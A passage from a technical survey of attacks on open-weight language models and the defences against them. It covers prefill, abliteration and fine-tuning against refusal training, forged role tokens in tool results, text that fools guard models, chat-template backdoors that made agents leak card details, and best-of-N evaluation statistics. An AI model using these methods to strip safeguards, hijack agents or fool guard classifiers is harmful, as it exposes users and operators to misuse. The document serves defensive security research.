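Hossain and colleagues also tried weaker attacks, with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. Against these, a defence called Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after they tuned its settings, but it did almost nothing against the full-strength attack. Defences like this may help somewhat when a company accidentally weakens a model's refusals while training it for a legitimate purpose, but they don't stop a determined attacker.

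Attackers can also get past tamper-resistant training without fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried prefill and abliteration on models trained with TAR and SEAM. On Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM, direct requests from one test set succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent with a prefill and 73 per cent after abliteration. With TAR, the figures were 5, 9 and 26 per cent.

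The prefill figures probably understate the danger, because Kuo and colleagues used only one generic opening. The abliteration figures apply to a persistent attacker, since a request counted as a success if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. With one version chosen in advance, the success rate was still 58 per cent for SEAM but only 6 per cent for TAR.

The researchers then built their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training. They tested it on the same model in a separate experiment.

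| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against the attack it was trained on but made no difference against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helped against both, but an attacker could still succeed on two-thirds of requests by using abliteration. TAR's result under abliteration also differed greatly from the 26 per cent in the earlier experiment, so its protection seems sensitive to the details of training and testing.

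INSEP, from November 2026, has the best published results against abliteration. The attack finds the refusal direction from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. INSEP trains the model so that the two groups overlap along that direction. If p is a request's position along it, the training reduces

d = (mean p of harmful − mean p of harmless)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless).

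Other terms preserve the model's existing refusals and its answers to harmless requests, because training could otherwise reduce d by removing the model's ability to refuse. INSEP also includes the training against compliant openings.

In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a harmful request scored higher along this direction than a harmless one 99.7 per cent of the time before training and 48.8 per cent of the time afterwards, which is about chance. A different direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it did not remove refusal. The model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the attack no longer located the part of the computation it needed to disable.

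Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, against four forms of weight editing and against prefill. The defended models averaged a harm score of 0.083, compared with 0.499 for the undefended models. The main drawback was extra refusals of safe prompts, which reached 22 per cent on Phi-4, while no undefended model refused more than about 10 per cent. When the attacker also looked for the refusal direction at other positions in the prompt, the worst harm score on the small Llama model rose to 0.33. Extending the training to those positions lowered it to 0.13.

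Ordinary fine-tuning defeated INSEP. After 100 steps of harmful training, the small Llama model scored 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. Six other defences fared about as badly, with a lowest score of 0.705, and four of them scored worse than the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main evaluation, partly because it is a separate threat with its own literature and partly because the defences scored so similarly against it. That is reasonable for ranking defences against abliteration, but a local attacker can use fine-tuning instead.

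### Why the cheapest route sets the attacker's cost

These results have a common pattern, in which a defence blocks one route and the attacker takes another. If c₁, …, c_n are the costs of all the routes to a forbidden result, through the context or through the weights, the attacker's cost is

C = min(c₁, …, c_n).

Suppose a defence raises the effort needed for one attack route from c to c′, and the easiest other route takes effort m. The attacker's minimum effort then rises by min(c′, m) − min(c, m). Once c′ exceeds m, hardening the first route further does not raise that minimum.

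The following costs are invented, in hours of work, to show how this plays out.

| Defences in the weights | Prefill | Editing out refusal | Fine-tuning | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Against editing | 1 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Against prefill | 50 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Against prefill and editing | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

On its own, the defence against editing does not slow the attacker, because prefill is still faster. The defence against prefill adds 49 hours to that route but delays the attacker by only three, because they can switch to editing. With both defences in place, the attacker turns to fine-tuning, and strengthening either defence adds no further delay.

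The minimum covers only the routes that a particular attacker can use. A customer of a hosting company that allows prefills has no access to the weights, so the same defence against prefill raises that customer's minimum from one hour to 50. Resistance to prefill can therefore be valuable in a hosted model even if it barely slows down someone who runs the same model locally.

Real measurements show the same gap between attack routes. On Qwen2.5-7B, latent adversarial training, a defence that trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, brought the harm score under prefill down to 0.002. After an automated tool edited the defended model's weights, the harm score was 0.862, about the same as on the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues therefore report both the average across attacks, which shows how many attacks a defence covers, and the worst result, which is what an attacker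 who can choose the attack will get.

Attackers can also combine methods. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SEAM, Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers to 20 per cent of requests with a prefill, 41 per cent with abliteration and 80 per cent with both. A developer who tests each method separately can miss a combination that takes little effort and works much better than either method alone.

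One objection is that many would-be misusers lack skill or patience. Some people who would type a prefill will never learn to fine-tune a model, so a defence that pushes them towards the weights may stop them. Bengio and colleagues also note that reversing some safeguards requires fine-tuning skills. This is a good reason to harden the easy routes first, but none of these studies measures how many misusers give up at each stage. Fine-tuning may also be a low barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack using thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although finding suitable training data could be harder.

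Edited models can also lose quality, which would make editing the weights less attractive to attackers. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harm scores without regard to ability, Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Such a model may comply with every request but be little use for difficult tasks. Careful attackers can limit this loss, however. For every model tested, the same researchers found effective attacks that preserved at least 90 per cent of the model's score. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, abliteration lowered the quality of ordinary answers in three of six comparisons and raised it in the other three, possibly because it undid damage from the safety training.

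Published copies weaken the objection about skill, because one capable person can do the work for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Safety researchers use such models too. Struppek and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both generated prefills with publicly available edited versions of Google's Gemma 3, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also used an edited Gemma. In the invented example, if a published copy took half an hour to find and download, the attacker's time would fall to half an hour in every row.

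Defences in the weights could still delay the first edited copy of a new model or lower its quality. Anyone who downloads the copy also needs hardware that can run it, which is an obstacle for the largest models. But once a good copy is circulating, the original model's resistance to tampering no longer protects anyone from the people who use the copy.

### Removing the knowledge instead of the refusal

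The defences described so far mostly leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop people from getting at it. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Filtering hinders every attack that relies on what the model already knows, including prefills and edits that remove refusal, because there is much less to extract.

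*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering against attackers who fine-tune the model to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while other defences have withstood only several hundred steps in outside tests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, taking orders of magnitude more computation to undo than safeguards added after pretraining. Its own experiments used protein models, not conversational ones. Filtering out viral proteins made these models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size.

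Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little about simple tendencies such as producing offensive text. It is unclear how to filter knowledge that has both harmful and legitimate uses, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities. One version of filtering that OpenAI researchers applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their methods to explain why filtering succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

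A developer also has to choose the filter before training begins, and may discover mistakes only at the end of a long and expensive training run. Filtering can't repair a model that is already public. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* needed less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, but it threw out many harmless documents.

An attacker can get around filtering by putting the knowledge the model lacks into its context. Casper and colleagues report that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when its context included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. The attacker needs no false history or prefill, but does have to find the right document or give the model a search tool that can find it. A model that knows nothing about a field may be worse at searching, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues know of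 no direct test of this in large models.

Some unlearning methods stopped models from using dangerous documents in their context, at least while the released weights were unmodified. An attacker running the model locally could undo that protection by modifying the weights, and no existing defence against documents supplied in context resists such tampering.

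## Defences that still work when an honest operator runs an open-weight model

Many operators of open-weight models want the model to behave, though people who say that nobody can defend such a model are usually thinking of operators who want forbidden output. Suppose a clinic runs a downloaded copy of Qwen on its own server to answer patients' questions and summarise referral letters. An attacker can send messages to the assistant or hide instructions in a letter, but can't change the clinic's software or its copy of the weights. The clinic holds the keys, the tokenizer and the logs, so it can use nearly every defence that a hosted provider uses, and it has no reason to switch them off.

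### Controlling the structure of the conversation

The clinic first has to make sure outsiders can write only the text of their own messages. It can store the history on its own server or sign the assistant's messages, as a hosted provider could. The server should also assign each message's role itself, so a false system message sent from a patient's browser has no effect.

This works only if visitors can't reach the serving program directly. If a clinic put a program such as vLLM straight onto the internet, every visitor could do whatever an API customer can. That would be much the same mistake as in the website plugins that accepted forged histories.

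Building the conversation on the server also prevents users from prefilling the model's reply. This helps most with models that consistently refuse harmful requests without a prefill, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking in tests by Struppek and colleagues. It helps less with the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered most of the harmful requests if the researchers just repeated them enough times.

The operator of an open-weight model should also limit how many attempts each visitor gets. If each attempt independently has a 1.5 per cent chance of success, cutting a visitor's attempts from 115 to five lowers the chance of at least one success from 82 per cent to 7 per cent. An operator such as a clinic can lock an account after a few refusals, but nobody can lock out a person running a private copy.

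### Keeping reserved tokens out of outside text

A letter to the clinic might contain the text of a role marker. The clinic's software should encode the marker as ordinary text, but common tokenizers don't do this by default. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers. In every one, marker text inside a user message could produce the reserved token, which the model can't distinguish from a marker inserted by the template.

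The usual remedy is a tokenizer setting that encodes special tokens in outside text as ordinary ones. With the setting on, 56.6 per cent of the tokenizers still allowed forgery, because it covers only tokens the model's publisher has declared special, and many publishers leave out the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The problem affected 85 per cent of the Qwen tokenizers and 72 per cent of the DeepSeek ones, but none from Meta, Google or OpenAI. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which together covered 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models.

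Zhan and colleagues also measured what an operator gains by encoding the markers as ordinary text. They gave agents a tool result containing a forged turn and counted how often the agent called the attacker's tool. Both encodings used the same text but different tokens. Ordinary encoding makes the sequence longer, so they also tested a version that kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. The added length made almost no difference. The table gives success rates for attacks that tried to make the agent use a harmful tool, on 400 cases per model.

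| Model | Markers as reserved tokens | Same markers as ordinary text | Role labels in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

On three of the four models, the operator removes most of the attack's success without changing the text. Qwen3-8B can apparently recognise the forged turn from its wording when it reasons before acting. With reasoning suppressed, the rate for ordinary text on that model fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent. The gain carried over to longer agent tasks, where it was 10 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 7 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 18 on Qwen3-32B in the shorter tests.

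An attacker who knows about the defence can regain most of the lost success rate. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 alternative spellings of the markers on each model and kept the one that worked best on separate cases. The attack's success rate returned to 92 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and reached 70 per cent on GLM-4.5, almost the undefended rate. On three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens that the model represents much like the real markers. Published weights make such tokens easy to find, so an open release helps this outside attacker even when someone else runs the model.

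Nameless tokenization closes the gap that the usual setting leaves. The template writes reserved tokens directly by number, and a separate encoder with no entries for those tokens handles all outside text. If E(t) is the set of tokens the encoder produces from a text t, and C is the set of reserved tokens, then

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t.

The guarantee holds for any spelling an attacker tries, and accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed (88.9 per cent, compared with 89.1). An operator can instead strip marker text from messages, but this damages documents that legitimately contain it. When Yang, Jang and Lim asked models to copy, count or redact marker text, accuracy was 2 per cent with stripping and 60 per cent with nameless tokenization. A clinic would rarely notice the difference, but a company whose assistant works on chatbot code would.

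Neither method stops injection in general. The next table gives average success rates for one injected instruction introduced in four ways. The first three rows cover five models, and the last covers the two whose templates have a tool role.

| How the instruction arrives | No defence | Stripping | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| In a forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 92.8% |
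| In a forged system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| In a forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 7.4% |

Stripping did better than the other defence against forged user turns, probably because it removes the appearance of a boundary as well as the reserved token. Forged system messages succeeded more often under both defences. The improvement on forged tool results came almost entirely from Qwen3.8-27B.

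These prompts contained only a task description, so even a plain injected instruction usually worked. The reserved token mattered more once the system message also included a sentence telling the model to treat the user's text as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that sentence cut the success rate of plain instructions to 4 per cent, but forged turns still succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Nameless tokenization lowered the success rate of forged turns to 50 per cent on that model, and from 99 to 23 per cent on Ministral-3-8B. The sentence alone stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma-4-31B but none on gpt-oss-20b, so the clinic has to test the combination on the model it uses.

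### Using a model that ranks instructions by source

Correct role markers help only if the model acts on them. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. An operator could train this defence out of the weights, but an honest one has good reason to keep it.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard also gives scores for the original gpt-oss models. In one test, the system message told the model not to grant access unless a secret condition was met, and a user message tried to make it grant access anyway. The 120-billion-parameter model passed 78 per cent of the time and the 20-billion-parameter model 64 per cent. They did better when the developer message contained a password to keep from the user, passing 100 and 95 per cent of the time respectively. Ranking is therefore too unreliable to be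 the clinic's only protection for anything important. The attacks also came from user messages, so the scores don't show how well the models would resist instructions in a referral letter that a tool fetched.

More specialised training can protect a model better but reduce its accuracy. Yang, Jang and Lim compared their method, nameless tokenization, with published models whose training or design separates instructions from data. These models resisted forged turns so well that adding nameless tokenization gave no further protection, but they lost 11.4 points of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

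An operator can also weaken the ranking by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training. A clinic that fine-tunes its model on past correspondence should repeat its security tests afterwards.

### Filtering messages and replies with guard models

A guard model is a second model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The operator can run it on incoming messages, retrieved documents and the main model's replies, and block whatever it flags. Several good guard models are open-weight, so the clinic can run one without sending patients' messages to another company.

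Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one version checks a reply token by token, so the software can stop an unsafe reply before it is complete.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a policy written by the operator and interprets it each time it classifies a text. A clinic could write a policy that allows a worried parent to ask about an overdose, a question that a general-purpose filter might block.

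Researchers usually score guards by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In Qwen Team's tests on English replies, the largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 83.9 out of 100 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 averaged 67.5. The Qwen3Guard average uses whichever of its modes, strict or loose, scored better on each test. *RealGuard* (2026), a later comparison, gave the same two models similar scores of 81.3, in strict mode, and 64.4. The choice of mode can matter as much as the choice of guard. On one set of user prompts, strict mode scored 68.9 and loose mode 82.8, while on another, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. The data sets draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, and a clinic would have to use real messages to decide where its own line falls.

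In a harder test reported by OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard had to apply several policies at once and get every label right. The larger version did so for 46.3 per cent of texts. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples may do better on complex risks. Because its reasoning guard is slow, the company uses smaller classifiers internally to choose which texts the guard examines.

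Guards are much weaker against an attacker who targets them. A guard reads its own instructions and the text it judges as one sequence, so it has the same weakness as the model it protects. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, left harmful requests unchanged but added text that imitated the guard's own task and offered something harmless to judge. The table gives results for two guards. The fourth column shows an attack chosen before the final tests, and the last column shows the most successful of 52 attack types.

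| Guard | Harmful texts missed without an attack | Harmless texts flagged | Flagged texts that got past with the preselected attack | With the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 10.7% | 27.8% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 12.0% | 71.7% | 100% |

Neither guard gave much protection against the preselected attack. Without the attack, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 56.5 per cent of harmful texts. If the attack got 71.7 per cent of those through, the guard still caught about 16 per cent of all harmful texts (0.565 × 0.283). The same calculation for Qwen3Guard also gives about 16 per cent. Kanwat measured only whether the guard let the text through, so the main model might still have refused some of these requests.

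Training can fix this particular weakness. Kanwat trained another guard, Shieldstral, to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. The success rate of attack types left out of the training fell from 75 per cent to between 0.8 and 1.6 per cent. But a search with access to the guard's scores still got past it on 47 of 50 requests. For 26 of those 47, harmless text that did not imitate the guard's task was enough.

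The clinic can hide its guard's scores from visitors, but an attacker with a copy of the same guard can compute them privately. If the clinic trained its own guard and kept the weights secret, attacks would be harder to find, although one found on the public version might still work. Attackers can also target guards through text planted in web pages. *WARD* (2026), which presents a guard for web agents, reports that existing guards missed many more malicious pages when the planted text was aimed at the guard, while its own guard's recall stayed nearly perfect in the same tests.

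Checking replies as well as messages gives the clinic a second chance to catch an attack. An attacker writes the message directly but can shape the reply only through the main model, so the output guard should be harder to fool. Kanwat did not test this arrangement.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages, ten of them harmful. If gpt-oss-safeguard performed as it did in Kanwat's tests, it would catch about six harmful messages and block about 119 harmless ones. Ordinary messages would probably cause fewer false alarms, because many of Kanwat's harmless texts resembled dangerous ones. But a clinic's patients ask about drugs, injuries and self-harm more than most people do, so the improvement may be smaller there.

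### Limiting what a deceived model can do

All the measures so far leave some chance that an attack will fool the model. Limits on tools restrict the damage when that happens. Let A be the set of all sequences of actions that the clinic's software allows the agent to take. Then

total harm from actions ≤ max harm(s) over s in A,

whatever the attacker puts in the context. A contains whole sequences because permitted actions can do more harm together, or when repeated, than any one of them does alone. The software has to enforce this limit. An instruction telling the model not to use a tool is only more text, which an attacker can try to override.

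The assistant that summarises referral letters might be able to read one patient's file and draft a note, but not send email, open web pages or read other files. A hidden instruction to forward medical records would then fail even if the model acted on it. The software can require a person's approval for actions that staff need, such as changing a prescription.

Restricting the assistant's permissions can't remove the risk from tools it needs for its job. The letter could still make the assistant write a false summary that a doctor might act on. The clinic can reduce this risk by showing the original letter beside the summary, but can't eliminate it without giving up the summaries.

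### Altered copies of the model

When the clinic runs a downloaded model, someone may have tampered with the copy, a danger it would not face with a hosted model. Developers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers then convert them into smaller files that are easier to run. One popular format, GGUF, puts the weights and the chat template in a single file. The template is a short program that runs on every request, so whoever makes the file can change the model's input without changing the weights.

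Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this on 18 models from seven families. Their altered templates looked for an ordinary phrase in the user's latest message. If T(m) is the correct prompt for a conversation m, the altered template produced

T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m) if the phrase appears, and T(m) otherwise.

The prompt differs from the original only when the phrase is present, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the change. A hidden instruction to give subtly wrong answers, triggered by the phrase, cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90 to 15 per cent. The attack worked about equally well in all four serving programs tested.

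Agents can act on the hidden instruction. In a test with an unmodified browser agent, the template activated when a checkout form asked for card details. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to a server the researchers controlled, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, the altered template achieved the attacker's goal in 61 per cent of cases with Mistral-8B, 69 per cent with gpt-oss-20b and 19 per cent with Qwen3-8B.

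Defences that inspect messages or tool results can't find this instruction, because it comes from the template. Marking untrusted data, a standard defence in AgentDojo, made no measurable difference. Limits on tools can still help because they apply after the model has read the prompt. A browser agent that could contact only the shop's own address could not have sent the card details elsewhere. Such limits help less when the harmful action uses a tool the agent needs for its job. In a second demonstration, a coding agent whose job was to write web pages added a link to hostile code to the page it was building.

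Download platforms don't reliably catch altered templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, and its security scans flagged none of them. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running local models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

A template is readable text, so an operator can compare it line by line with the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues point out that a platform checking everyone's files this way would also flag many legitimate changes. A single clinic has an easier task because it knows which changes it made. It can also ignore the bundled template and load the developer's version, as long as it confirms that the serving program uses that version.

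Altered weights are harder to detect because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. The clinic can check for alterations by comparing the downloaded file's hash with the one the developer published, since changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The clinic must get the published hash from a source it trusts, because an attacker who uploads an altered file can list that file's hash beside it.

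A developer's hash also can't verify a volunteer's smaller version, because even an honest conversion changes the file. The clinic can download the original weights, check them against the hash and do the conversion itself. Otherwise it has to trust the volunteer. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification by different parties, and any stage could introduce harmful behaviour.

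A match proves only that the clinic has the file the developer released. Zingg and colleagues note that hashes and signatures don't show how the developer trained the model, and that a few poisoned documents in the training data are often enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Customers of hosted models also have to trust the developer on this, as well as trusting that the API runs the advertised model.

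### Companies that serve open-weight models to others

A company that sells access to Qwen or gpt-oss through an API can use every defence that a closed model's provider has. It can check customers' identities, apply the template, handle reserved tokens, refuse prefills, run guards, keep logs and close accounts. For an outside attacker, such a service can be as hard to manipulate as a closed one with similar defences and an equally resistant model.

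However, the host and its customer have to divide the work. The host controls the tokenizer and template, while the customer writes the system prompt and decides what the tools can do. If a shoe shop gives its assistant unlimited refund powers, the host probably can't tell that this is unsafe. The shop, in turn, probably can't fix the host's mistakes in handling tool markers.

The host's defences against a customer who wants forbidden output work only on its own service. A banned customer can move to a less careful host or download the weights. The host can't stop the misuse by itself, but it avoids taking part, and its logs may help investigators.

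Moving to a private copy is harder with larger models. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and technical skill to run and fine-tune, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced attackers. A careful host can therefore stop some people who couldn't run such a model themselves, provided no other host will serve them. A ban does little more than inconvenience someone using a model that runs on a laptop.

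Fixes for open-weight models spread slowly because each host has to install them separately, and Tse and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees hosts will. The provider of a closed model can update it for everyone at once.

### Which defences work in which situation

In the table, "effective" means that a correctly installed defence blocks the manipulation it targets. "Partial" means it reduces the attacker's success or covers only some cases, and "void" means it offers no protection. The first column of verdicts covers a user who wants forbidden output from someone else's service, whether the model is closed or open-weight. Of the defences listed, only instruction ranking is in the model's weights.

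| Defence | Provider against user | Honest operator against outside attacker | Attacker as operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the template on the server | Effective: the server assigns the roles | Effective: visitors and documents can't choose their roles | Void: the attacker runs the server |
| Encoding or stripping reserved tokens | Partial: blocks real markers, but imitations can work | Partial: large gains on some models, which a determined attacker can mostly recover | Void: the attacker can insert any token |
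| Storing or signing the history | Partial: stops app users, but many APIs accept assistant turns from developers | Effective: visitors can't rewrite past turns, though they can still imitate them in a message | Void: the attacker owns the record and the key |
| Refusing prefill | Effective: the user can't write the start of the reply | Effective against visitors; planted documents could never write a prefill | Void: the attacker can start the reply with any text |
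| Guard models | Partial: they miss some harmful text, and attackers can target them | Partial: the same weaknesses, and the attacker may have a copy of the guard | Void: the attacker can remove them |
| Limits on tools | Partial: they restrict actions but not harmful answers | Effective for forbidden actions; the attacker can still misuse permitted ones | Void: the attacker sets the permissions |
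| Limits on attempts, and bans | Partial: they slow the user, who may open new accounts or, if the weights are open, run a copy | Partial: they slow attacks on the service, but not rehearsal on a private copy | Void: nobody else counts the attempts |
| Loading the developer's own template | Void: users don't supply the template | Effective against altered templates, but not altered weights | Void: the attacker chooses the template |
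| Instruction ranking | Partial: the model sometimes follows the user over the system message | Partial: text that sounds like a higher role can still succeed | Void: the attacker writes the highest-ranking message and can retrain the model |

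## How an evaluation should state what access it assumed

A defence that stops one attacker can do nothing against another, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which attacker the testers assumed. The attack success rate, which testers usually report, can range from zero to more than three-quarters for a single model, depending on how they set up the test.

The table below gives results for planted instructions against three Claude models. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's system card of February 2026. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from Gray Swan, a security firm that describes the same public competition as Dziemian and colleagues. The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

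| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | Public competition | Share of all attempts | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Benchmark of "very strong" attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
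| Opus 4.5 | The same benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not comparable | 0% |
| Opus 5 | General injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

These figures are compatible. The competition counted an attack only if the agent carried out a harmful action and also hid it from the user, and the rate includes every weak attempt submitted. The benchmark started from strong attacks. Someone who quotes 0 per cent for Opus 4.6 and someone who quotes 78.6 per cent can both be citing the system card correctly.

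### How attempts add up

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes five tries has a 4.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against the same model, the chance rises to about 68 per cent (1 − 0.99¹¹⁵) with 115 tries, the number Struppek and colleagues allowed for each request in their prefill study, and to 98 per cent with 392.

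Real attempts are rarely independent, and some are hardly separate attempts at all. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks that keep the best of many tries, describes a test that sent the same prompt a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off. The replies differed only through side effects of how the server groups requests. The study recommends counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of tries. A result near 1 means the tries really differed.

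Requests also vary in difficulty. Suppose a model complies with ten of a test's 100 requests on one try in ten, and never complies with the other 90. The average success rate on a single try is 1 per cent, as before. But after 115 tries the attacker has succeeded on about ten requests, rather than the 68 expected if all were equally difficult. For any given average, uneven difficulty lowers the combined rate, because more of the extra tries go to requests that have already succeeded or never will.

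For example, Opus 4.5's rate on one try was 4.7 per cent. The independence formula predicts 38 per cent after ten tries and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a spread of values, one for each request. They assume that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For large N, the success rate after N tries is then approximately

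1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small a means that many requests almost never succeed, so the rate climbs slowly. A tester who has measured the rate after n tries can project it to a larger number N:

rate(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − rate(n)) · (n/N)^a.

Feng and colleagues used this to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries from the results of 100. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. As a rough example, the Opus 4.5 figures for ten and 100 tries give an a of about 0.25. If the curve kept its shape, an attacker would succeed within 1,000 tries about 79 per cent of the time.

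Which of two attacks does better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack that made random changes to the text did worse than a more elaborate one on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A report that gives results for only one number of attempts can therefore favour either attack.

The formula errs in the opposite direction when an attacker learns from refusals. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, made roughly 50,000 attempts against each of several frontier models with fixed templates, and at most 0.2 per cent succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. A large number of attempts does not make a test thorough if they all follow the same few patterns.

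The same caution applies to a test with no successes. If n independent tries all fail, the success probability could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 6,000 failures, that is about one success in 2,000 tries. Even this limit applies only to attacks like those tested. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, says that one run of 6,000 failed attempts guarantees nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

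### Who decides that an attack succeeded

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and judged the results in three ways. The first method counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second used a trained classifier, and the third used Qwen3-30B to rate whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. For an attack that translated requests into less widely used languages, these methods gave success rates of 96, 63 and 3 per cent respectively. When the researchers read the replies that the classifier had selected from one model, 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

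Judges also make mistakes at different rates on different models. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent and a judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so the measured rates are 60 per cent and 46 per cent, and a reader would see a difference in safety that does not exist.

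Repeated tries produce more false successes as well as more real ones. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1 per cent of failed replies as successes would report a success on 39.5 per cent of requests after 50 tries each, even if every attack had failed. Testers who check their judge on single replies should therefore also check it on the best reply from many tries.

### What a report has to state

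To make a success rate interpretable, testers need to give the following details.

- Who the attacker is, what they want, and which other models and tools they have.
- Which parts of the context the attacker can write: the system prompt, user turns, tool results or past assistant turns.
- Whether the attacker can write the start of the reply, the reasoning text or special tokens. Testers should list these separately, since a host may allow one and block the others.
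- Whether the attacker can read the activations or change the weights.
- How many attempts the attacker gets for each request, whether one success is enough, and whether they see earlier replies. The budget in money, computing and time belongs here too. Nguyen and colleagues recommend counting calls to helper models and judges separately, because two attacks with equal numbers of replies can differ greatly in cost.
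- Which filters, system prompts, rate limits and account bans were active, and whether the provider exempted the testers from any of them.
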